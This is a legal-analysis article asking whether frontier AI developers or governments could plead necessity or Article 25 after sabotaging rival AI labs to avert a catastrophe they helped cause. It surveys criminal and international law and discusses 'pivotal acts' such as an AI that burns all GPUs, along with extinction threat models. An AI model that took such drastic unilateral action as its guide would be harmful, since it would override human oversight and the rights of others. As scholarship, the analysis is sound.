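# Self-created peril: can AI developers invoke necessity for risks they helped cause?

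## What a necessity claim is, and why the claimant's part in the danger matters

Necessity is the claim that breaking a rule was warranted because nothing else could avert a much greater harm. Defendants raise it in criminal courts, and states raise it against one another under Article 25 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Many legal systems refuse or limit the claim when the peril is self-created, meaning that the person or state claiming necessity helped cause the danger.

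The problem now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, an article in the legal news service Law360, reports that executives at these companies increasingly say their technology could one day threaten humanity's existence. A developer that believed this might hack or destroy a rival's systems to prevent a catastrophe, then plead necessity, even though its own research and products had helped create the danger.

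### The firebreak

The American criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, describes a camper van whose defective muffler starts a forest fire. The driver burns a strip of land as a firebreak to limit the damage, and prosecutors charge him with arson. Suppose that he had carelessly put off repairing the muffler, that the strip was a neighbour's wheat field, and that the village on the far side survived.

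Legal systems word the test for necessity differently, but it usually has four elements:

- The danger must be serious and imminent. A fire that will reach the village within the hour qualifies, and a dry summer that makes fires more likely does not.
- The claimant must have had no lawful alternative. If a fire crew was on its way with enough water, or the neighbour was at home and willing to agree, the driver had no need to break the law.
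- The act must do less harm than it prevents. A wheat field weighs less than a village, but a second village would not.
- The danger must not be of the claimant's own making.

A hiker who came upon the same fire and burned the same field would meet all of these. The driver did the same thing and saved the same people, but he may have no defence because of what he did before the fire started.

How much that earlier conduct counts depends on whether the legal test is contribution or fault. A person contributes to a danger by being one of its causes, blameworthy or not. Among the statutes Robinson surveyed, Colorado's allowed the defence only where the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor", which on its wording excludes even a driver who could not have known about the muffler. Under New York's, the test was whether the situation arose through the actor's fault. Robinson thought rules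 like Colorado's plainly wrong, because someone who causes a danger without fault deserves no more blame than someone who had no part in it.

Self-defence also permits one harm to prevent another, but it depends on the conduct of the person harmed. Killing an attacker takes one life to save another, and Robinson explains that the law sides with the defender because it also counts unjustified aggression as a harm to the social order. The neighbour in the firebreak case attacked nobody and loses his crop because of where his field lies, so the driver must show that the good clearly outweighs the harm.

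A developer that acts against a rival might plead either defence. If the rival is about to release a system that will kill people, stopping it resembles stopping an attacker. A rival that is only running a research programme similar to the claimant's is harder to classify. It is not an innocent neighbour, but it looks more like a second contributor to the same danger than like an attacker.

### Justification, excuse and the profit from one's own wrong

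Criminal lawyers divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justified act is permissible. In Robinson's account, it meets the definition of an offence but prevents a greater harm or serves a greater interest. An excused act is wrong and does net harm, but the actor does not deserve blame, because of a disabling condition such as insanity or a threat that a reasonable person could not have resisted.

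The distinction between justification and excuse affects what other people may do, because the law generally allows self-defence against conduct that is merely excused but not against conduct that is justified. The neighbour therefore had a right to fight the driver off only if burning the field was excused rather than justified. The distinction may also decide whether a company can lawfully strike back when a competitor attacks its computers. A developer will nearly always need a justification. Excuses rest on impaired perception, understanding or self-control, and a firm that planned an operation over weeks with its lawyers and engineers can hardly claim any of these.

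The rules on self-created peril rest on an old maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Its best-known application in American law is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which New York's highest court refused to let a young man inherit under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned, even though the will was valid and no statute disinherited murderers.

The maxim fits some firebreak cases better than others. If the driver started the forest fire on purpose, as a pretext for burning the field of a neighbour he hated, a successful necessity claim would give him what he schemed for. The careless driver gains little from burning the field, because the benefit goes to the village, so his only advantage is an acquittal. A developer falls between these two. It may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but disabling its rivals also removes competition and could leave it in sole control of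 a very valuable technology. The maxim therefore has more force against a developer than against the careless driver, even if neither of them schemed.

### The pivotal act

Writers on AI risk call the drastic version of such a step a "pivotal act", in which one actor decisively ends the danger from other AI projects. The question of necessity arises when the actor does this without the other projects' consent.

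Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the subject, coined the term "pivotal act", according to the online explainer *What are "pivotal acts"?*. He meant something more specific by it than many people do now. Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, applies the term in its entry *Pivotal act* to actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". At first "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, but by late 2021 researchers were reserving it for good events that settle the outcome or greatly improve the odds. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a participant in these debates recalls first hearing the term discussed in 2020, and much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. The writer thinks most people picked it up from context without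 reading the definition.

The definition of "pivotal" is deliberately narrow. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human. A black ace is a catastrophe and a red ace is a success. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% is not, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, however welcome.

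That narrowness helps in judging a necessity claim, because an act that leaves the danger in place has not averted it. *What are "pivotal acts"?* notes that an attack on a single AI laboratory might count under the term's common, looser usage, but not under Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky points out that if someone stopped only Facebook's AI laboratory, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later. A developer that sabotaged one competitor would therefore have trouble showing that it had saved anyone.

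The comparison of harms is, on its own, far less demanding. In a world of about eight billion people, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves some 80 million lives in expectation, and almost no damage to a rival's property outweighs that. Once a court accepts extinction as the harm to be averted, this element rules out very few claims. The outcome then depends on the other elements, which are how near the danger is, what lawful means of averting it remain, and who created it.

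Yudkowsky argues that no weak pivotal act exists. In his view, preventing every other group from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, takes a great deal of power, and an AI system with that much power is not safe merely because it is limited. His example is an AI that burns all GPUs, the chips companies use to train their models. If he is right, only frontier developers, the few organisations with the strongest AI, could perform a pivotal act. The research that gave them this means of rescue also created the danger, whereas the driver in the firebreak case could have borrowed his matches from anyone.

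Others dispute that one actor has to do it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that merely planning a pivotal act makes rival laboratories more fearful and more reckless. Critch (2022), *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes an alternative in which many states and companies each build part of a defence against runaway AI, including devices that could disable the hardware it runs on. He calls this a pivotal process and admits that it would be very hard to coordinate. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He pointed out that someone would have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused.

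Their disagreement bears on the requirement that no lawful alternative exist. If a collective process could work in time, a developer that acts alone does not meet that requirement. If Yudkowsky is right that any effective plan involves coercion, the developer can still be at fault for not asking governments to use it, since a government can act under laws that a company cannot invoke.

Some people are already trying a lawful route. Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026 to freeze the development of frontier AI, citing cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. The nonprofits treat the developers as the source of the danger. As long as this or a similar suit might succeed, a developer will also find it harder to argue that breaking the law was its only option.

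### The cases closest to a developer's claim

The closest court cases involve protesters. Stop AI is an activist group that wants a permanent ban on building such systems. Before a trial set for January 2025, members announced that they would plead necessity for blocking OpenAI's entrances, on the grounds that the company "is building something that could kill everyone". The next month one of them, Guido Reichstadter, put a chain through the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes him as claiming a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to life.

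Wynd Kaufmyn, who sat in front of the chained door with him, became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer planned a necessity defence and subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for evidence of the danger. The subpoena failed. The jury heard testimony from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, and found her guilty of four misdemeanours. The judge dismissed one on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

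The verdict gives little guidance on necessity. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes the jurors as unconvinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law. The prosecution's announcement, SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, does not mention the defence. It says police told the protesters they could carry on from the public sidewalk a few feet away, which would count against any claim to have had no lawful alternative. California's appeal courts have also been unsympathetic to activists who claim necessity. The lawyer John Simpson explains in *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* that in April 2026 one of these courts rejected the defence from an animal-rights campaigner who had entered poultry farms, though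 it reversed two of his convictions because of a faulty jury instruction.

Kaufmyn did not help build the technology she feared, so her case did not raise the issue of self-created peril. A developer's claim would raise it, because the company claiming to have averted the danger would also be accused of creating it. Judging that claim means applying rules made for other kinds of emergency.

### Three possible answers

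A court could hold that the driver's part in starting the fire bars his claim, and convict him of arson for burning the field. Colorado's wording leads to this result. The rule is simple, but it treats a man who saved a village like one who burned a field for no reason. Under the same rule, an AI developer who helped cause a danger would have no necessity claim for any emergency act against a rival, however many lives the act saved.

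The court could instead accept the claim and punish the earlier conduct. The driver would commit no crime by burning the field, but he would answer for carelessly starting the forest fire. The court would judge the rescue and the carelessness separately, but it could punish the earlier conduct only if that conduct was an offence. This is a difficulty with AI, since training a larger model or raising money for the next one is ordinarily lawful. A developer could have done a great deal to create the danger without committing an offence.

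Alternatively, the claim could be allowed with conditions. Robinson reports a compromise from another criminal-law scholar, George Fletcher, under which the driver keeps his defence but has to compensate the neighbour for the field. Compensation is the obvious condition for a developer too, but if the company has just disabled its competitors, the price of their hardware may be small compared with what it gains. Conditions that address that gain would have to specify who controls the technology afterwards and whether the developer must halt its own programme too.

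## Applying the criminal law on emergencies the defendant helped create

A developer that broke into a rival's systems in the United States would probably face federal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to damage another organisation's computers without authorisation. The Act provides no necessity defence, so the developer could plead necessity only if federal judges may add a defence that Congress did not include.

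### Whether federal law recognises necessity

The U.S. Supreme Court has never settled that point. *United States v. Bailey* (1980) concerned prisoners who had escaped from the District of Columbia jail and blamed the conditions there. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider duress, an excuse for people who commit crimes under threat. The justices declined to define the limits of duress or necessity in escape cases, but they held that both fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. An escaped prisoner also had to justify staying at large after the emergency ended. A developer that seized a rival's servers and kept them for months could face the same objection.

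Twenty-one years later, in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court cast doubt on the whole defence. The case concerned a Californian group that supplied marijuana to patients. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, refused to read a medical necessity defence into the federal drug statute. The official summary of the decision calls it "an open question" whether federal courts may ever recognise a necessity defence that no statute provides.

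The Court's reasoning could hurt a developer. The drug statute had one express exception, for government-approved research, and the justices refused to add another. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also has an express exception, for authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, and prosecutors could argue that Congress meant to allow no others. That argument is weaker for hacking than for marijuana. Congress had already decided against marijuana's medical use by putting it in the most restricted class of drugs, but it has never considered whether a company may hack a rival to prevent a catastrophe.

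Federal appeals courts have continued to recognise the defence. The Third Circuit (2024), the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, includes necessity in its model jury instructions. Defendants there have mostly raised it when charged with possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. The court reads the defence narrowly in those cases and says it rarely succeeds.

State law is hardly more favourable to defendants. Michael Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that most states, like the federal government, have refused to enact any form of the defence, so where it exists it often rests on court decisions alone. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, surveyed how the states treat defendants who helped to create the emergency. Kansas, North Dakota and West Virginia had not recognised necessity at all. Of the states that had considered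 the matter, none allowed the defence to a person who created the emergency on purpose, but they disagreed about people who had helped to create it without meaning to.

### Contribution without fault in Colorado and California

Under Colorado's statute, any conduct by the defendant that gave rise to the situation defeats the claim. Idaho's courts apply the same rule without a statute. Wisconsin is stricter in one respect, because its necessity defence covers only pressure from "natural physical forces". A danger from AI would fall outside it even if the defendant had nothing to do with AI. DeGirolami traces this limit to an older English rule. In 1596 the lawyer Francis Bacon allowed necessity where an act of God or of a stranger had caused the emergency, and refused it to anyone who had got into the emergency through their own fault.

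The American Law Institute objected to rules like Colorado's when it drafted the Model Penal Code, its 1962 model criminal statute. Its example was a man who breaks the speed limit to get his pregnant wife to hospital. He helped cause the emergency by fathering the child, but nobody would blame him for that.

California also denies the defense to defendants who contributed to the emergency, but only if their contribution was substantial. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, lists six things a defendant must prove. The first five concern the emergency, the lack of an adequate legal alternative, the risk of creating a greater danger, and whether the defendant honestly and reasonably believed the act was necessary. The sixth is that the defendant "did not substantially contribute to the emergency". OpenAI and Anthropic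 both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so this requirement could well decide a state prosecution of either company.

The instruction does not define "substantially" or mention fault. As it is worded, the camper driver would lose his defence even if a mechanic had passed the muffler the day before, because the muffler started the whole fire. An AI developer is one of several contributors to the danger from AI, so a small or late entrant could argue that its share was insubstantial. A frontier developer would find that hard to argue, particularly because the defendant has to convince the jury that, more likely than not, it did not contribute substantially.

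### Fault in New York

Section 35.05(2) of New York's Penal Law allows an emergency measure where the situation was "occasioned or developed through no fault of the actor" (New York State Senate, *Justification; generally*). The state first recognised necessity when it adopted this provision in 1965, as its highest court recounts in *People v. Craig*. Delaware, Illinois and Missouri have similar statutes, and DeGirolami found this fault test to be the most common American position.

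The New York rule is milder than California's for a defendant who contributed a great deal to the emergency without being at fault, such as the driver whose mechanic missed the fault in the car. It can be harsher on someone who contributed a little through carelessness, because it sets no minimum share. It also treats all degrees of fault alike. Robinson points out that under such a rule, the driver who carelessly neglected his muffler and the man who deliberately set the forest on fire would both lose the defence, and a court would convict both of intentional arson for burning the firebreak.

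It is also unclear what the defendant must have been at fault about. The driver may have been careless in having a bad muffler, but it is less clear that he was careless about the risk that the muffler would throw a spark, that the spark would start a forest fire, that the fire would threaten a village, or that the village would need a firebreak across somebody's field. Each step is harder to foresee than the one before, and the statute does not specify which one counts. A developer's case has similar steps. The developer publishes a training method, a rival copies it and builds something dangerous, and there is no lawful way to stop the rival in time.

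It is also unsettled whether the fault must be criminal. In *People v. Lemmo*, a New York appeal case, a man claimed an emergency to explain why he had fled from the police. The judges ruled that no reasonable view of the evidence, including his own testimony, left him free of fault, so the jury never considered the defence. A Mississippi case that DeGirolami discusses, *Stodghill v. State* (2005), shows how broadly fault can be read. A man who had been drinking with his girlfriend drove her to hospital when she began to have what looked like seizures. The state's supreme court rejected his necessity claim on other grounds, but added that a fault requirement would stop people using the defence when careless or excessive drinking had caused the emergency. DeGirolami objects that drinking at home is not a crime, and that the man's drinking had not caused her illness.

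That disagreement matters to developers, whose earlier conduct was mostly legal. If fault requires a crime, a developer that trained its models lawfully was not at fault, however reckless the training looks in hindsight. If ordinary carelessness is enough, a jury could find fault in a decision to release a model before testing was complete.

The burden of proof partly offsets the breadth of New York's rule. The jury instruction in *People v Newman* requires the prosecution to disprove necessity beyond reasonable doubt once the defendant has offered some evidence of it. A developer whose fault was debatable would therefore be better placed in New York than in California, where it would have to prove the defence.

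### Federal tests for people who put themselves in a corner

Federal courts that consider the defendant's earlier conduct usually apply a narrower test. In the Third Circuit, a defendant must not "recklessly place himself in a situation where he would be forced" to commit a crime. The model instruction's alternative wording covers situations in which it was "probable" that the defendant would have to choose whether to commit one. Florida and Maryland courts apply much the same test, and an Arizona statute similarly bars the defence if it was "probable that the person would have to engage in the proscribed conduct".

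This part of the test bars the defence only if the defendant was reckless about ending up with a choice between a crime and a disaster. Recklessness about the danger alone is not enough. The camper driver was careless in putting off a muffler repair, but it was unlikely then that he would one day have to burn a wheat field. He would probably keep his defence here, though he would lose it in California and might lose it in New York.

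DeGirolami finds the odd result that a man who planned a murder so carefully that no emergency was likely could claim necessity if one arose anyway, while a clumsier murderer could not. A developer might benefit similarly if it had made detailed plans to deal with dangerous rivals through the courts and the government, and those plans unexpectedly failed.

Federal courts disagree on whether defendants lose the defence if they got into the situation through negligence. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, denies it to those who "recklessly or negligently" put themselves there. In *United States v. Annette Pierce* (2013), a woman convicted of kidnapping and carjacking objected that this wording let the jury reject her duress defence for negligence alone. She wanted the Model Penal Code's rule, under which such negligence defeats the defence only for crimes of negligence.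 The court found no clear error, because the instruction followed its precedents, and noted that she had passed up chances to escape. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit used the same wording when it upheld a judge's refusal to put duress to the jury. In *Dixon* (2006), the Supreme Court also listed negligence among the grounds for losing the defence, but the justices were only assuming that the trial court had stated the test correctly.

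These formulas pose another problem for developers. The Third Circuit requires an "immediate, unlawful threat of death or serious bodily injury". If a rival is training a model legally, the developer may be unable to show an unlawful threat, regardless of its own part in the danger.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has a model instruction, *Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, that would suit a developer better. It requires that the defendant chose the lesser evil, reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected to prevent it and had no reasonable legal alternative. The harm need not come from an unlawful threat, and no element concerns who created it. Schwartz wrote in a 2008 note in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that this definition is typical of federal law.

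The same attack on a computer in San Francisco could thus lead to different results in the city's state and federal courts. In state court, the developer would have to prove that it had not contributed substantially to the emergency. The federal court's necessity instruction would not require this, although its commentary says the defence traditionally covered "physical forces beyond [an] actor's control". A prosecutor could argue that a company's own technology was never beyond its control. The choice of defence also matters, because the Ninth Circuit's *Justification (Legal Excuse)* (2018), which the federal court mostly uses for illegal gun possession, bars people who recklessly put themselves in the situation.

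### The Model Penal Code

Under section 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code, a defendant who was "reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation" that forced a choice between two harms loses the necessity defence, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is sufficient fault. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligence means failing to notice such a risk when one should have.

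Suppose the camper driver had seen sparks coming from his muffler for weeks and kept driving through dry forest. He recklessly caused the fire, then burned the neighbour's field on purpose to save the village.

If prosecutors charge him with arson, and the offence requires an intention to burn somebody else's property, section 3.02(2) does not remove his defence, because recklessness is not enough to prove the offence. The jury should acquit him if the village was in real danger and the firebreak was the lesser evil.

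If prosecutors instead charge him with recklessly damaging property by fire, recklessness is enough to prove the offence, so he loses the defence. He burned the field intentionally, and the Code treats an intentional act as satisfying a requirement of recklessness, so the jury should convict him.

If he had never noticed the sparks, though a careful driver would have, he would have been only negligent. He could plead necessity against both charges and would lose the defence only against an offence of negligent damage. The drafters explained that they did not want someone whose real fault was carelessness to be convicted of an intentional crime, but still wanted to allow conviction for a crime of carelessness.

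For a developer, this could mean a conviction for a lesser offence instead of immunity or full liability. If it had recklessly helped create the emergency, and its attack on a rival's data centre cut power to a hospital and killed a patient, it could plead necessity to a murder charge that required intention or knowledge. It could not plead necessity to manslaughter, which under the Code requires only recklessness.

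Robinson identified gaps in the rule in 1985. It covers reckless and negligent defendants but omits those who create the emergency on purpose. Read literally, it would let a man who deliberately started a forest fire keep the defence that a careless driver loses. DeGirolami avoids this result by reading the provision to remove the defence whenever the defendant's fault in creating the emergency matches the fault that the charge requires. On that reading, a deliberate fire-setter has no defence to intentional arson.

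Robinson's other complaint is that the provision treats each offence as if it required a single level of fault. For example, one offence in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act consists of *intentionally* accessing a computer without authorisation and *recklessly* causing damage. If a state with the Code's necessity rule had a similar offence, lawyers could argue either way about whether recklessness "suffices" to prove it, and a reckless developer's defence would depend on the answer.

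Section 3.02(2) also restricts the defence for defendants who had no part in creating the danger. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, a statute that follows the Code closely, applies the restriction to anyone who was reckless or negligent "in appraising the necessity for the actor's conduct". A developer that misread a rival's progress and attacked a system that was far from dangerous could lose its defence on this ground alone.

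Few American courts would apply the Code's rule, despite its prominence in textbooks. Hoffheimer calls the Code's necessity defence "bad law almost everywhere". DeGirolami lists Arkansas, Hawaii, Maine, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania as states that adopted the provision on earlier fault nearly word for word. The wording still varies, and Maine's *Competing harms* statute requires criminal negligence. The Arkansas Supreme Court has said that a defendant who created the situation cannot use the defence at all, despite the state's statute.

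### Canada, England and Germany

Canada's leading case is *Perka v. The Queen* (1984). A ship carrying more than 30 tons of marijuana towards Alaska developed engine trouble in bad weather and took shelter on the coast of Vancouver Island. The crew unloaded the cargo because they feared that the ship would capsize. Prosecutors charged them with importing drugs into Canada, and the crew replied that they had never meant to land there.

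The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the prosecution's argument that people who were already committing a crime could not plead necessity. Brian Dickson, writing for the majority, treated necessity as an excuse for people who have no real choice, and held that earlier wrongdoing does not by itself defeat it. The defence fails if it was "clearly foreseeable" to a reasonable observer that the defendant's actions would probably lead to an emergency that required breaking the law. Smuggling drugs past Canada does not usually lead to an emergency that requires landing them there. The Court still ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider whether the crew had a reasonable legal alternative.

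*Perka* would help a developer on foreseeability, but it treats necessity as an excuse, which a company that planned its act for weeks can hardly claim.

English law on duress is much stricter about what a defendant should have foreseen. In *R v Hasan* (2005), a man who worked for a woman involved in prostitution said that her boyfriend, a violent drug dealer, had forced him to commit a burglary. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury did not have to decide whether he foresaw pressure to commit a crime of that kind. The House of Lords restored the conviction. Most of the judges held that people who choose to associate with criminals cannot rely on duress if they foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of *any* compulsion by threats of violence. Baroness Hale would have denied the defence only if the defendant actually foresaw a risk of pressure to commit crimes.

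*Hasan* would not apply directly to a frontier developer, because it concerns people who associate with criminals, which developers do not usually do. A developer would more likely plead duress of circumstances, a related English defence for people who break the law to escape death or serious injury. If a court applied the reasoning in *Hasan* to that defence, it would fail if the developer should have foreseen that a dangerous rival might force it to act, even if it never foresaw committing a crime in response.

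German law treats a self-created peril differently depending on whether the defendant claims a justification or an excuse. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act to avert a present danger if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed and the act is an appropriate means. The section has no exception for people who caused the danger, and most German commentators accept that they can still rely on it, though their earlier conduct may count in the weighing of interests. Many would refuse the justification to someone who created the danger as a pretext.

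Section 35 excuses a person who commits an unlawful act to avert a danger to the life, limb or liberty of themselves, a relative or someone close to them. The statute denies the excuse if the person could be expected to put up with the danger, for example because they caused it. Most commentators require more than bare causation before denying the excuse. Even when the excuse fails on this ground, the court may reduce the sentence.

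The driver could therefore rely on section 34 for burning the field, because a village far outweighs a crop. Section 35 would apply only if the balance were closer, for example if he had sacrificed a stranger to save himself. His part in starting the fire would then count heavily against him. Section 34 is the relevant provision for an AI developer trying to save millions of strangers. The defendants would be its executives and engineers, since German criminal law applies only to individuals and a company can face only regulatory fines.

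### What a developer's warnings would prove

Many of these tests depend on what the defendant foresaw, and frontier developers have published a good deal about what they foresee. A prosecutor could show the jury an executive's essay on the risk of human extinction as evidence that the company knew of the danger and kept building. This is the conscious disregard of risk that recklessness requires, although the prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustifiable. A developer would answer that it took the risk to stay ahead of less careful companies.

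The developer could not easily disown the essay, because it would need the essay for its defense. In California, it has to prove that it honestly believed the emergency act was necessary and that a reasonable person would have agreed. Years of public warnings are good evidence of honest belief. A company that had always dismissed the danger would have trouble explaining why it attacked a rival to prevent it.

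Still, a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe proves only that the company foresaw a danger, not that it foresaw having to break the law. People who foresee a danger normally expect someone to deal with it lawfully. The driver who noticed sparks might have expected the fire brigade to put out any fire, and a developer that asked for regulation might have expected governments to restrain its rivals. Under *Perka*, or the tests in Arizona and the Third Circuit, the extinction essay would not be enough to rule out the defence. It would be far more damaging if the company had predicted in an internal memo that governments would act too late and that it would have to disable its competitors' data centres itself.

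Under other rules, the essay alone could be decisive. In New York, a jury might think it was at least careless to race ahead after such a warning. The reasoning in *Hasan* would also count against a developer that foresaw a dangerous rival but did not foresee committing a crime itself. In California, the essay would add little on whether the developer contributed to the emergency, because that test does not depend on foresight.

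An essay from 2026 bears on what the company knew when it built later models, but it does not prove what the company knew when it published a breakthrough in 2019. A developer that kept training larger models after warning about them would be adding to the earlier conduct it had to answer for. Saying nothing would not be safe either where negligence is enough, as in the Fifth Circuit, because prosecutors can use other people's warnings to show what a reasonable company would have known.

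An individual employee may keep the defence even if the company or its chief executive has lost it, because the tests concern the particular defendant's conduct. An engineer who joined a month before the emergency act, for example, may have contributed almost nothing to the danger. The engineer would still have to satisfy the other requirements, including the lack of any lawful alternative.

A developer might plead self-defence if a rival was about to release a lethal system, but self-defence has its own rules on earlier conduct. Many states deny it to a person who provoked the attack or started the fight, though Robinson notes that most of them restore it if that person withdraws and makes the withdrawal known. In *State v. Jackson* (1963), a man quarrelled with another over a dice game in a clubroom, and later returned and killed him. Arizona's highest court held that he would lose the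 right to defend himself only through an act "willingly and knowingly calculated to lead to conflict". By analogy, a developer that had publicly stopped its own programme before acting would have a better claim than one still competing to build AI. The table below lists necessity rules roughly from strictest to mildest; none has an equivalent provision for withdrawal.

| Law | Threshold | Required fault | Effect |
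|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Any conduct that gave rise to the situation | None | Bar |
| California | Substantial contribution to the emergency | None | Bar; defendant must prove there was no such contribution |
| New York | Occasioning or developing the situation | Any fault | Bar; prosecution must disprove the defence |
| England (duress, *Hasan*) | Choosing to associate with criminals | Foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of compulsion by violence | Bar |
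| Fifth Circuit | Getting into a situation where a crime was likely | Negligence | Bar |
| Canada (*Perka*) | Actions likely to lead to an emergency that requires breaking the law | Clearly foreseeable to a reasonable observer | Excuse fails |
| Third Circuit; Ninth Circuit (justification) | Getting into a situation that would force a crime | Recklessness | Bar |
| Model Penal Code | Bringing about the choice of evils | Recklessness or negligence | Defence lost only for offences which that level of fault can prove |
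| Germany, section 35 (excuse) | Causing the danger | More than bare causation, on the usual view | Excuse usually fails; court may reduce the sentence |
| Germany, section 34 (justification) | None in the statute | None in the statute | No automatic bar; may count in weighing interests |
| Ninth Circuit (necessity) | None in the instruction | None in the instruction | No express bar |

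## Applying Article 25 when a state helped create the danger

A government might have its intelligence agency corrupt a foreign laboratory's training run in an emergency, or order a company to do so. Criminal courts try people and companies, so the tests in California or Canada would not decide whether the government had acted lawfully. The other country would accuse the government of breaking international law, and the government could then plead necessity under Article 25.

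### When a developer's act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) cover only states. A developer that hacks a foreign rival on its own initiative cannot rely on Article 25. Its act becomes the act of a state mainly in these situations:

- Under Article 4, a state answers for its own organs, such as a military cyber unit.
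- Under Article 5, it answers for a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, if the company acts in that capacity. A statute licensing developers to disable dangerous AI systems abroad might have this effect.
- Under Article 8, it answers for a company that acts on its instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it answers for a private act that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Verbal approval is not enough.

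These rules also apply to hacking, the subject of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's 2025 report *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*.

A company's acts do not become the state's merely because the state funds it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, ruled on abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but the Court would not hold it responsible for the abuses without proof that it had effective control of the operations. Likewise, subsidising an AI laboratory does not by itself make a government responsible for the laboratory's hacking. The subsidy could still count as the government's own contribution to the danger.

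A successful plea under Article 25 would protect only the state. An engineer who carried out the sabotage and faced trial in California would still need a defence under Californian law.

### What Article 25 requires

The Commission worded Article 25 in the negative to stress how exceptional the plea is. A state may not invoke necessity unless its act is the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Even if the state meets these conditions, it cannot invoke necessity if the obligation it broke excludes the plea or, under paragraph 2(b), if "the State has contributed to the situation of necessity".

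Several of these terms favour a government that fears an AI catastrophe. The essential interest may belong to the international community, so a state could claim to be protecting humanity, not just its own people. The evidence must clearly establish the peril, but it need not remove all doubt about the future.

A state can also invoke necessity against a country that has done nothing wrong. Unlike self-defence and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful reprisals against a lawbreaking state), necessity does not depend on what the other state did first. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article on cyber operations, treats this as a reason for strict limits. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, part of an online guide to cyber law, adds that a state may act against a danger from private parties without attributing their conduct to any government. A dangerous AI project may well belong to a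 private company whose home country has broken no rule.

The "only way" requirement is much harder to satisfy. The plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a costlier or less convenient one. Alternatives include working with other states or through international organisations.

The British government's response to the *Torrey Canyon* wreck in 1967 is the kind of case the Commission had in mind. A Liberian oil tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and its oil threatened the coast. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. No country protested, although Britain never offered a legal justification. Nobody could accuse Britain of helping to cause the wreck. A government that had spent years promoting frontier AI would have a weaker case for necessity, because it could be accused of contributing to the danger.

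### Why necessity is easier to lose than distress

The Commission was more lenient towards states that helped cause the situation in two related defences than it was in necessity. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible for a state to meet its obligation. Distress applies when someone acting for the state, such as a military pilot, has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. A state loses either defence only if the situation is "due, either alone or in combination with other factors", to its own conduct, but it loses necessity if it "contributed" to the situation.

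Suppose an air force has been slow to replace a worn part, and one of its aircraft runs into a violent storm. The pilot lands without permission in a neighbouring country to save the crew. The worn part made the aircraft a little harder to handle, but the storm caused the emergency. The state would probably keep its defence, because the Commission accepts in its commentary that a state pleading distress may well have contributed to the situation, even if indirectly, and gives priority to saving lives.

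A government acting to prevent an AI catastrophe could not plead distress, even though it would also be trying to save lives. That defence covers only people with whom the state's agent has a special relationship, and the Commission assigns wider emergencies to necessity. A government trying to save five million strangers therefore cannot rely on the more lenient rule available to a pilot rescuing a crew of five.

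The Commission explains that necessity "needs to be more narrowly confined". An emergency landing usually does little harm to the neighbouring country, whereas necessity lets a government override another country's rights on its own assessment of the danger. The commentary's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which Germany tried to justify as necessity.

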